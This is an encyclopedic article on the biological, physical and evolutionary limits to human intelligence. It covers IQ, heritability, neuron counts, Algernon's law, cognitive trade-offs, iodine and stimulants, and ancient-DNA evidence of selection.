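# Biological and physical limits on how intelligent humans could become

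## What would it mean for people to become more intelligent?

Human intelligence is the general mental ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. By most measures, humans have far more of it than any other animal. Psychologists have studied how people differ in intelligence for over a century, but there is less research on how far the upper end of the human range could rise. The brain has limited space and energy, signals take time to cross it, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. Natural selection also shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, which greater intelligence only sometimes helps. Some of these limits would stop an attempt to make people more intelligent, while others have already loosened.

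### General intelligence and IQ

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem unrelated. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at spotting the rule behind a series of shapes. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind this pattern. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found the pattern in all of them (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). In a varied set of tests, g accounts for about 40 percent of the differences in people's scores. Narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and having a good or bad day account for the rest.

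Nobody knows what g is in the brain. It could be a single property, such as the efficiency of neurons, that helps with everything. But Godfrey Thomson showed how the same correlations could arise without one, because if every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them. If g is one property, a single change might improve all of a person's thinking, while on Thomson's account an enhancer would have to improve a great many abilities at once. Either way, two different sets of tests rank people by g in much the same order, and Deary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and scores at about 80.

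IQ expresses that ranking as a number. *Binet's Error* explains that test designers grade each question's difficulty by the proportion of people who get it right. They then give the whole test to a large sample, compare each person's total with those of others the same age, and fit the results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, of 15 points. A person who scores 115 therefore did better than about 84 percent of the comparison group, and a person who scores 130 is in roughly the top 2 percent.

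IQ scores do not measure an amount of intelligence. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier still treats IQ as an interval scale, on which equal gaps are supposed to mean equal differences. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* presents the stricter view that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people but do not measure the distances between them. On either view, a gain of 15 points moves a person up a ranking, for example from the middle of the population to the level that about one person in six now reaches. The scores do not show how much the brain would have to change to produce that gain, or whether the same change would raise someone from 145 to 160.

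"IQ 200" is even harder to interpret, because it has had two meanings. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. Test makers gave up this method, which makes little sense for adults because their scores do not keep rising with age. On the modern definition, 200 is 6.67 SD above the mean. The bell curve puts about one person in 76 billion at that level, and since that is roughly nine times the number of people alive, no comparison group exists. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) gives tables for a widely used children's test that run up to 210. But only 16 of the 2,200 children in the sample behind the tables scored 150 or more on any of the test's composite scores, and the highest full-scale IQ in a separate group of 108 highly gifted children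 was 162. The top of the tables is based on the shape of the curve because no children scored that high.

Haier would like to use a ratio scale instead, one with a true zero, like length or weight. One candidate is reaction time in milliseconds on standard tasks, which the psychologist Arthur Jensen championed. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* takes a similar approach to testing AI systems. It rates tasks by how demanding they are on a scale with an absolute zero, so that a task at level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as one at level 3. Haier knew of no such scale for human intelligence in 2014, and nearly everyone who writes about enhancement still states their results in IQ.

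### Three different goals

Making humans more intelligent could mean raising the average, producing more people at today's top level, or producing people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Evidence about one of these goals often has little bearing on the others.

Average intelligence can rise without a new kind of brain, and in some sense it already has. *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It* puts the rise in IQ over the twentieth century at more than 30 points. The average score is still 100 only because test publishers keep comparing people with newer samples. The causes of this rise, called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, remain unclear, and according to Haier, it is unsettled whether general intelligence (g) rose or only performance on the tests.

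Physics and the properties of neurons also can't rule out having more people as intelligent as those now at the top, because such people already exist and have brains of ordinary construction. Having more of them might, however, come with worse health or lower fertility. Raising the average would greatly increase their number, because the bell curve is so thin at its upper end. About one person in 740 now scores above 145 on IQ tests. If the average rose by 15 points and the spread stayed the same, about one in 44 would, or about 17 times as many.

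No living example proves that a person could be more intelligent than everyone who has lived. IQ could not measure such intelligence, because it ranks people against each other and there would be nobody comparable to rank the person against. The case that it is possible therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from the physics of neurons, comparisons with other animals, and extrapolation from the genetics of people who score within the normal range.

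### Heritability and thousands of variants

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Geneticists write it as a ratio of variances, where variance is the square of the SD:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

The classic way to estimate the heritability of intelligence is to compare twins. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so if identical twins have more similar scores, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. This assumes that fraternal twins have environments as similar as those of identical twins. Heritability estimates from twin studies rise from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.6 in adulthood, according to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*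 (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026).

Heritability estimates from DNA are lower. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used whole genomes from UK Biobank, a very large British health study, to estimate a heritability of 0.33 for scores on its short reasoning test and 0.71 for height. Comparing relatives in the same study gave 0.41 for the reasoning test. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that twin studies overstate heritability by a factor of about two, averaged across many traits, because relatives share environments as well as genes. Gusev also notes that when the Wainschtein team corrected for ancestry and birthplace, their estimates for the reasoning test and education fell from between 0.48 and 0.61 to about 0.33, while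 the estimate for height barely changed.

So part of what looks like genetic influence on test scores is geography. But random error in the test also pulls the low figure down, because it counts as non-genetic variance. The Biobank test has only 13 or 14 questions, and people who take it twice get scores that correlate at about 0.6, as van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*. Dividing 0.33 by 0.6 roughly corrects for this error and gives 0.55 for the steadier ability underneath. About a half, with a wide margin on both sides, seems a reasonable working figure for adults. The larger the genetic share, the more that choosing or editing genes could change.

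A highly heritable trait is not necessarily fixed. In the Flynn effect, for example, average IQ scores rose by about two standard deviations in a few generations, much too fast for changes in the population's genes to explain. Yet Flynn made clear that the rise did not affect the heritability of scores within a generation. Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to the variation among people in one population, so it does not predict what would happen to all of them if their circumstances changed, or if someone gave them combinations of genes that nobody in the population has.

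Intelligence is also polygenic, meaning that the genetic part of the differences between people comes from many variants, places where one person's DNA differs from another's. The largest analysis so far, by van den Berg and colleagues, covered 490,700 people and identified 620 variants, but most remain unidentified. *Bidirectional genetic overlap between bipolar disorder and intelligence* estimates the total at about 10,300, and *Bidirectional genetic overlap between autism spectrum disorder and cognitive traits* gives figures that add up to about 11,700. A common variant typically shifts a score by less than a tenth of an SD, or 1.5 IQ points, and most shift it by far less. Some rare variants that disable a gene have larger effects, but these lower the score, by between a quarter of an SD and a full SD.

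Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, that one version of each raises it slightly, and that the two versions are equally common. Everyone carries two copies of each variant, so the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with an SD of about 71. Someone whose genes place them two SD above the average has roughly 10,140. Real variants differ in effect and frequency, so these numbers are only illustrative, but very able people do mostly have slightly more of the favourable versions of the same variants that everyone else has. There is no single gene to switch on, so any genetic method has to work on the combined effect of many variants, which researchers estimate with a polygenic score.

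Adding up the effects of genetic variants assumes additivity, meaning that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants are present. This looks like a good approximation within the normal range. Deary and colleagues cite a study in which one kind of non-additive effect, interaction between the two copies of the same gene, accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in complex traits. Those data come from people with ordinary mixtures of variants, so they are much weaker evidence about a person with thousands more copies of favourable variants than anyone has had.

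### The brain in figures

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, fills about 1,350 cubic centimetres and runs on 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that the brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses 20 percent of the energy the body spends at rest, and that this share is 65 percent in newborns.

Neurons are the cells that do the signalling. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, if the combined input is strong enough, sends an electrical pulse down its axon, a long fibre that branches at the end. The tips of the branches form synapses, the contact points where the pulse influences the next cell, usually by releasing a chemical. Many axons are coated in myelin, a fatty sheath that makes the pulse travel faster. Tissue made up mostly of these coated axons is called white matter because it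 looks pale, while grey matter contains the main bodies of the neurons. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is grey matter and carries out much of perception, planning and reasoning. It uses about 80 percent of its energy for communication.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places 16 billion of them, or 19 percent, in the cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. These figures are more uncertain than their popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion to a study of four male brains, which on ordinary statistical assumptions is compatible with a true average from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory counted the neurons of five elderly women and estimated that the average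 was between 61 and 73 billion. In that group, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Counts for the cortex vary just as much. Three studies found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had twice as many cortical neurons as others.

### Four kinds of limit

An obstacle to greater intelligence may come from physical law, the materials that make up cells, the path that evolution happened to take, or practical matters such as safety and measurement. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these, but the distinction matters because an intervention that removes one kind of obstacle may leave another in place.

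Thermodynamics limits how reliably a brain can signal, because heat makes everything jiggle at random and a signal has to stand out from that noise. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that information, noise and energy are linked, so any brain or machine needs more energy to signal more reliably. Such laws limit intelligence, but there is no reason to think the limit is close to the human level. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) observes that no physical law forbids a system much more intelligent than a human brain.

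The materials of the cell impose tighter constraints. Neurons produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's outer membrane. Heat sometimes opens a channel at random. In a thick axon, which has many channels, one stray opening makes no difference, but Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false pulse. Axons therefore can't be made ever thinner to fit more neurons into the brain. This limit doesn't apply to computers, which don't use ion channels to signal.

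Evolution's path sets a different sort of limit, because natural selection never reached some designs that would work. Selection can only modify what already exists, and each modification has to be good enough for its owner to survive. Korteling and colleagues argue that abstract reasoning, which they take to be less than 100,000 years old, runs on neural machinery that evolved for perception and movement. Their example is lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. This sharpens contrasts, which helps us see the edges of objects, but they suspect that it distorts judgement when a person has to weigh quantities accurately. This is an interpretation, and they offer no experiment that isolates the effect. If they are right, a brain made of the same cells could reason better than ours does, and someone who altered brains on purpose would not have to wait for selection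 to produce one.

Measurement is a practical limit. Suppose a treatment raised people's IQs from 160 to 175. A trial could hardly confirm this with existing tests, because very few people score that high, leaving almost no comparison group, and because, as Haier notes, the error in a score is often larger at the top of the range. Practice on the test could also raise scores. Researchers would need a new kind of test to find out whether the treatment had worked.

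## If intelligence is useful, why has evolution not given us more?

Any proposed way of raising intelligence faces an objection from evolution. If more intelligent people survived and reproduced better, and a small change to the brain could make people more intelligent, natural selection should have spread that change long ago. A treatment that seems to raise intelligence without any drawback therefore probably has one that nobody has noticed yet.

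### Algernon's law

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gave the objection its name and put it as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes first the mouse and then a man far more intelligent, until both lose everything they gained. The reasoning behind the law has five steps:

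1. Among our ancestors, more intelligent people left more surviving children, other things being equal.
2. Mutations that affect the brain arise all the time, so any change that a single mutation can make has probably occurred in many people.
3. Selection spreads mutations that increase the number of surviving children.
4. A single mutation that greatly raised intelligence at no cost would therefore have spread to everyone by now.
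5. If a simple change would still make people much more intelligent, it must have reduced survival or reproduction in some other way.

Selection might have got stuck because the parts of the brain depend on each other so tightly that changing one breaks the rest. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, since the mechanisms behind human reasoning are recent and have had little time to become so dependent on each other. But if they are recent, selection has also had little time to improve them.

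The argument is about mutations, but most people who cite it are thinking of drugs or surgery. It applies to a treatment only if a mutation could have had the same effect. A mutation can easily make the body produce more or less of a chemical that it already produces. Penicillin is easy to take as a drug, but a mutation couldn't easily make the body produce it, because building it takes a long series of chemical steps.

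Yudkowsky compared Algernon's law to Murphy's law, which engineers should know by heart even though it has exceptions. Yudkowsky's version in a mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution* (2002), includes the word "probably". Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has tested many supplements, developed the idea under the name "the Algernon argument", as *What is Algernon's Law?* notes. Gwern looks for loopholes in the law's wording, such as enhancements that are too complicated for a mutation to produce, too small to count as major, or bad only for reproduction. Gwern mainly uses the argument to judge nootropics, which are drugs and supplements meant to improve thinking. Nutrition researchers have studied huge numbers of people, and Gwern thinks they would have noticed another deficiency as damaging as a lack of iodine or iron. They have found none for decades, so few such easy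 gains probably remain.

*Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a 1997 mailing-list post, compares the brain to a computer, which doesn't run faster if someone doubles the wattage. On this view, a real gain in intelligence needs extra resources, such as more or faster neurons, and anyone who proposes adding them has to explain why evolution hasn't already done so.

### Three ways to meet the challenge

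In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned the objection into a test for individual proposals. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that limited intelligence have changed. Our ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that used more energy could have caused them to starve, and a larger head at birth could have killed both mother and child. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. The demands on the brain have changed as well. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of an earlier chapter, notes that a hunter-gatherer needed to keep scanning the surroundings for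 predators and enemies, whereas an office worker may need to look at a spreadsheet for hours. It suggests that a person today might benefit overall from being better with abstract symbols, even if they became worse at smelling or at finding their way by landmarks.

Another answer is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people want other things too. Contraception is the clearest example. People want it because it reduces the number of children they have, and for the same reason selection never gave us the ability to turn off our fertility at will. The same reasoning would explain why evolution had not given us an enhancement that made people happier or more able but less fertile, even if people wanted it.

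The last answer is that evolution could not produce some useful traits and has not had time to spread others. No animal could have grown a silicon chip to help it calculate, however useful the chip would have been. Selection also works through small steps, each of which has to be beneficial immediately. The appendix may have survived for this reason. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery that was often fatal, so people might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix gets infected more often than a larger one, so a gradual reduction would have killed people. An engineer, by contrast, can plan several changes together even if each would do harm alone. In other cases selection has not had enough time. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35 percent of the world's adults have it.

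Bostrom and colleagues qualify this last answer. Even if evolution could not have used the proposed method, we still need to explain why it did not reach the same result by another route, if one was available.

### A memory pill and a drug that replaces sleep

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a pill that appears to improve long-term memory. Suppose it works by making a receptor in the brain more active, and its only known side effect is that the brain burns more energy. The pill passes their test because the trade-off has changed, as a few extra calories a day mattered in the past but matter very little now.

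Suppose that the pill has no effect on energy use. A mutation could have made the same receptor more active, so a lack of tools doesn't explain why evolution didn't produce the effect. The remaining explanation is a difference between what evolution selects for and what people want. Perhaps the pill makes people remember frightening events so vividly that they avoid risks their ancestors had to take in order to eat or find a mate. Someone who wants to do well in exams might accept that drawback, and the pill would pass again. But if nobody can think of a drawback, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because one probably exists and could be a disease that appears years later.

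Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are harder to justify. Sleep saves energy, which matters less when food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that researchers understand poorly, so plentiful food alone does not show that we need less sleep. The body already makes chemicals that keep us awake, so selection could have shortened sleep. What we want also does not obviously differ from what selection favored, because if sleep maintains the brain, we want that maintenance as much as our ancestors needed it. On present knowledge, then, none of the three answers explains why evolution has not already reduced our need for sleep. Long trials could still show that such a drug is safe, but a few nights of good work on it are poor evidence of that.

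The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test overrates evolution as a designer. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution would only make the test too cautious. Their reply seems right about false alarms, but a proposal can also pass too easily. Bostrom and colleagues pass a proposal once they have one sufficient reason why the trait did not evolve, though they admit that there may be others. The memory pill, for example, could burn more energy and also damage the kidneys. Plausible stories about our ancestors' lives are also easy to invent and hard to check, so passing the test is a reason to run a trial but cannot replace it.

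### When more of an ability is worse

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig are more pessimistic. They argue that mental abilities already balance competing needs, so raising one often makes a person worse at the same task or a different one. Hills thinks a "supermind" is unlikely ever to exist, according to *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about their paper.

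Attention is their best example, and they give a simple model of it. Suppose that after *t* seconds on a task a person has gained 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) units of reward, so that most of the reward comes early, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The average reward per second is then:

(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) ÷ (*t* + 5)

Earnings per second are highest when the person switches after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stays for 10 seconds earns about 36 percent less per second, and someone who leaves after one second also earns less. A drug that makes people concentrate for longer will therefore help those who switch too soon and harm those who already switch at the right time.

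Some drug trials fit this pattern. In one, modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamine helped the weaker performers on a word-association task and made the stronger ones worse. Chance can produce part of such a pattern. If researchers divide people by a single imperfect score, low scorers will tend to do better next time and high scorers will tend to do worse, with or without a drug. Dividing them by a separate test, such as an IQ test, largely avoids this problem.

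The evidence on memory is thinner. Hills and Hertwig cite the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria's patient Shereshevskii, who could remember almost anything but complained of a poor memory for faces because their expressions kept changing. They suggest that remembering every detail interferes with abstraction, but this is an interpretation of one unusual man. Hills also mentions post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people can't stop remembering a terrible event, but that disorder involves particular memories and doesn't show what a generally better memory would do. Experimenters have found that people with more working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once, more often miss their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. It is debatable whether this is a disadvantage, since they were supposed to ignore the conversation.

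The press release gives only one example for general intelligence (g) itself. It reports that Ashkenazi Jews have a higher average IQ than the general European population, apparently because of selection over the last 2,000 years, and also higher rates of inherited diseases of the nervous system such as Tay-Sachs. Hills and Hertwig suggest that the higher IQ and the diseases are connected, but this is conjecture. Their occurring together doesn't show that the variants behind the diseases raise intelligence, because harmful variants can also become common by chance in a population descended from few ancestors, as this one is.

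Some evidence also counts against widespread trade-offs between mental abilities. Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and hundreds of studies since have found the same. If the brain could improve one ability only by taking resources from another, we would expect the opposite. But differences in overall brain health could still hide a trade-off that everyone faces. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some people have more money, although each of them could have bought a better car by choosing a smaller house. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, look for trade-offs at this deeper level, between general properties such as performance, robustness and flexibility. A brain tuned for the highest scores might cope less well with damage or with a change of task. Hills and Hertwig's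 argument is therefore fairly strong for attention, where too much is easy to define, and weak for g.

### Iodine, rising test scores and stimulants

Iodine is the usual counterexample to Algernon's law. *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (JanBrauner, 2019) mentions it alongside coffee as a simple intervention that worked. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth before birth, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can cause cretinism, which includes serious intellectual disability. Adding iodine to salt costs pennies per ton.

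Gwern's *Iodine and Adult IQ meta-analysis* estimates that iodine during pregnancy or infancy raises IQ by up to 13 points in the worst-off regions. It also quotes a review of studies of children aged five and under, in which those short of iodine scored 6.9 to 10.2 points lower than those who had enough. But the 10.2-point figure comes from only two randomised trials, and many of the other studies failed to account for other differences between the children. A separate review of randomised trials in pregnancy found only two that followed the children's development, and in these iodine reduced cretinism but did not improve intelligence. So iodine clearly prevents severe disability, but its effect on the average child in a deficient region is less certain than the larger estimates suggest.

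Iodine does little to raise intelligence after birth. Gwern combined studies of iodine supplements in schoolchildren and adults and found that, apart from a few outliers, the benefit was close to zero. Too much iodine can also do harm. When health authorities first iodised salt, many people whose bodies had adapted to a shortage developed thyroid disorders. In parts of China with very high natural iodine levels, IQ is lower where the levels are higher.

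None of this contradicts the law. Iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation can make the body produce it. This explanation is incomplete, because selection could perhaps have made the thyroid need less of it. A stronger reason is that iodine repairs a deficiency. It lets a child's brain develop as it would have with an ordinary diet, but it does nothing for people who already have enough, and an enhancement would have to improve those people.

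The Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores, is harder to explain as the repair of a deficiency. Iodine alone can't account for a rise of more than 30 points, because it added at most 13 even in the worst-affected regions, and the rise happened in countries where most people were not severely deficient. If people really became better at reasoning, changes in how they lived were enough to achieve it, and nobody has identified a biological drawback. That would count against the stronger claim that evolution has left the brain running at full capacity. It would not refute Yudkowsky's version, because no mutation could have supplied schools, smaller families or better medicine. If people mainly became better at the kind of puzzle found in IQ tests, the rise has little bearing on the law.

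Stimulants are a fairer test, because they act on chemical systems that mutations alter easily. If boosting those systems made everyone much more intelligent, that would count against the law. But people of average or above-average ability often gain almost nothing from amphetamine, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) or modafinil, and some get worse. In *Not so Smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave healthy adults each of these types of drug and a placebo, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer on each problem and tried more moves, but they chose their moves less well and their final bags were worth less. The drugs seem to have made people try harder without making them think better. Coffee keeps tired people alert, but this is a much smaller benefit than a lasting rise in g, and high doses cause anxiety and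 shaky hands.

### How much the law rules out

The law is strongest where a change would have greatly increased the number of surviving children, which is not the same as greatly increasing IQ. In the simplest model, if carriers of a mutation have a reproductive advantage *s*, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. To go from one person in 10,000 to half the population, this ratio has to grow 9,999-fold, which takes

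ln(9,999) ÷ ln(1 + *s*) generations.

For an advantage of 0.1 percent, this comes to about 9,200 generations, the figure Bostrom and colleagues give. At 27 years per generation, that is roughly 250,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed. An advantage of 5 percent would need only about 190 generations, or roughly 5,000 years.

If a single mutation could have added 15 IQ points and led to 5 percent more surviving children, a hidden drawback would be the natural explanation for its absence. If the same 15 points had led to only 0.1 percent more, the mutation could be rare today without any hidden drawback. Nobody knows how many more surviving children a hunter-gatherer would have had with 15 extra points. Strength, resistance to disease and getting on with the rest of the group may have mattered more.

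The law therefore gives good reason to doubt any pill that is supposed to make healthy people far more intelligent without any drawback, if a single mutation could have had the same effect. It is a much weaker objection to changing thousands of genetic variants at once. Each variant has a tiny effect, so selection acts on it slowly, while new mutations keep adding harmful ones. Nobody has ever had the favourable version of all of them, but this does not show that the combination is dangerous, because even a harmless one would be extraordinarily unlikely to arise by chance. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 1996, noting that people could combine changes that evolution would need aeons to put together.

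## Is human intelligence still being shaped by selection, and at what cost?

Algernon's law is most persuasive if selection has already brought intelligence to a balance, where the drawbacks of any further gain would reduce the number of surviving children as much as its benefits increased it. Evolution would then have already used up the improvements with only minor drawbacks. But if intelligence was still changing in recent millennia, some variants that raise it with only minor drawbacks may still be spreading.

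Even in animals, there is little direct evidence that the more intelligent leave more offspring. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species in which researchers tested animals' learning or memory and then recorded how well they survived or bred. Of the 211 relationships between test performance and survival or breeding, more than 70 percent were not statistically significant. Most of the rest favoured the better performers, and a link was more likely when researchers had measured general ability rather than one narrow skill. The review did not check whether the studies were large enough to detect a modest advantage, so the null results are only weak evidence that there is no advantage.

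### Why people still differ

If selection always favoured higher intelligence, the best version of each gene should eventually reach everyone, and people would stop differing genetically. One reason they still differ is mutation load, the mildly harmful variants that everyone carries because selection has not yet removed them. Each child starts life with roughly 70 new mutations. Most do nothing, but a few damage a gene. In the simplest model, a harmful variant settles at the frequency where mutation creates new copies as fast as selection removes old ones:

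frequency ≈ *u* ÷ *s*

Here *u* is the chance per generation that a mutation damages a given copy of the gene, and *s* is the fraction by which a damaged copy reduces the number of surviving children. If *u* is one in a million and *s* is 1 percent, one copy in 10,000 will be damaged. A person has two copies of each gene, so across 10,000 such genes they would carry two damaged copies on average. If *s* were 0.1 percent, the average would be 20.

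Other variants persist because they help only in some settings. *Beyond Comorbidity* (Griffin, Gosrani and Eccles, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause disease. A variant called ApoE4 raises the risk of dementia in old age but may have helped its carriers to have children when they were young. Some traits are helpful only while they are rare. The setting can also change, as it did for a variant of the immune gene *TYK2*. People with two copies of this variant are very vulnerable to tuberculosis. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) found that the variant's frequency rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent, perhaps because different diseases had become common. Researchers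 have not shown that many of the variants behind intelligence behave like this.

The third reason is that variants with small advantages spread slowly. Akbari and colleagues cite theory that a population's average for a trait reaches a new optimum in about 100 generations, but that selection takes another 10,000 to 100,000 generations to remove the remaining variation. So we can't tell from differences in people's intelligence whether the average has reached a balance, and need evidence of change over time instead.

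### Two million years of larger brains

Fossil skulls provide the longest record of human brain size. About two million years ago, early members of our genus had brains of around 600 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 today. That is a gain of 750 cubic centimetres in roughly 74,000 generations, or about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. The brains of living people commonly differ by more than 100 cubic centimetres. Selection for larger brains must therefore have been very weak on average, strong only in bursts, or opposed most of the time by the disadvantages of a large brain.

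Brain size has since stopped increasing. The earliest known members of our species, who lived about 300,000 years ago, already had brains of about modern size, and Neanderthal brains were at least as large. Fossils can't show whether brains stopped growing because the drawbacks of a larger one were too great or because extra size was no longer useful.

A sudden recent decline in human brain size looks doubtful, though a slow one remains possible. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 skulls and dated a decline to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that brains shrank because people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same skulls in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and found no such decline. More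 than half of the skulls came from the last century, and very few from the period of the supposed decline. DeSilva's team still maintains that brains have shrunk since the ice age, but bodies also became smaller, which could explain part of any difference. Akbari and colleagues found no trend over the last 10,000 years in the genetic variants associated with brain volume today.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

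DNA from old bones and teeth allows a more direct test, because geneticists can count how common a variant was at different dates. Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years. The main difficulty is migration, because if farmers with one set of variants replace hunters with another, the frequencies change even though no variant helped anyone have more children. The team therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other. They then tested, for each of 9.7 million variants, whether ancestry and date together predicted its frequency better than ancestry alone. At 479 places in the genome, they estimated a probability above 99 percent that there had been steady selection in one direction.

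They also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people, using effects estimated in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, the scores rose by 0.74 SD for intelligence tests, 0.63 SD for years of schooling and 1.12 SD for household income. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend faded towards zero. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, while a part of the score linked to language stayed flat. The two studies probably share many skeletons, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

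The rise of 0.74 SD is measured in SDs of the score, which captures only part of the genetic influence on intelligence. If the score accounts for a tenth of the variance in IQ, one SD of the score corresponds to √0.1, or about 0.32, SD of IQ. The rise would then predict a gain of about 3.5 IQ points, not the 11 points that 0.74 SD of IQ would represent. Variants that the score misses may also have shifted, so the total genetic change could have been larger.

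The greatest statistical danger is that the correction misses some of the effect of migration, which can produce even a large trend without selection. Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the score for height without any correction, but the trend disappeared when they corrected for migration. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* similarly attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry from the steppe herders who moved west in the Bronze Age, rather than to selection.

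Akbari and colleagues made two further checks on schooling, and both showed a rise. The first used variant effects estimated in East Asians, whose population history does not match Europe's. The second used effects estimated within families, which population history should not confound, but there were so few families that the evidence was only modest. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) ran a separate search, *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, and found only 31 clear signals across five regions of the world. They attribute most of the difference from Akbari and colleagues' count to stricter statistical thresholds, but they consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify the weaker signals. They did not test a score for intelligence.

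Even if the variants changed because of selection, ancient people may not have become better at reasoning. There are no IQ test results from the Bronze Age to check, and few people at the time could read. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, points out that a score relies on markers that people tend to inherit together with the variants that matter, and that these pairings differ between populations and over time. Many of the variants that raise the scores for schooling, income and intelligence also lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection for leaner bodies after the spread of farming could have raised the cognitive scores as a by-product. Akbari's team tried to separate the part of schooling that reflects ability from the part that reflects personality and circumstances, but could not tell which part selection had favoured.

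Genetic variants associated with higher test scores today probably became more common in this region until about 2,000 years ago. This casts doubt on a long-standing balance, but it is much weaker evidence about how ancient minds worked.

### Schooling and family size today

The direction has reversed in at least two rich countries. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) examined Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with a higher genetic score for schooling had children later and had fewer of them, even compared with others who had spent equally long in education. The average score fell by about 0.010 SD per decade, roughly 16 times as fast as the earlier rise, which works out at about 0.0006 SD per decade from Akbari's figure. If the decline continued, it would cancel ten millennia of gains in a little over 600 years,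 although this comparison is rough because the two teams used different scores.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human capital mediates natural selection in contemporary humans*, found that among about 410,000 British people, genetic scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health also predict fewer children. The pattern was concentrated among poorer people and younger parents, and it reversed once the analysis accounted for age at first birth. This suggests that people with high scores have fewer children because they start later, not because they are less able to have them. They probably start later because they would lose more education and earnings by becoming parents early.

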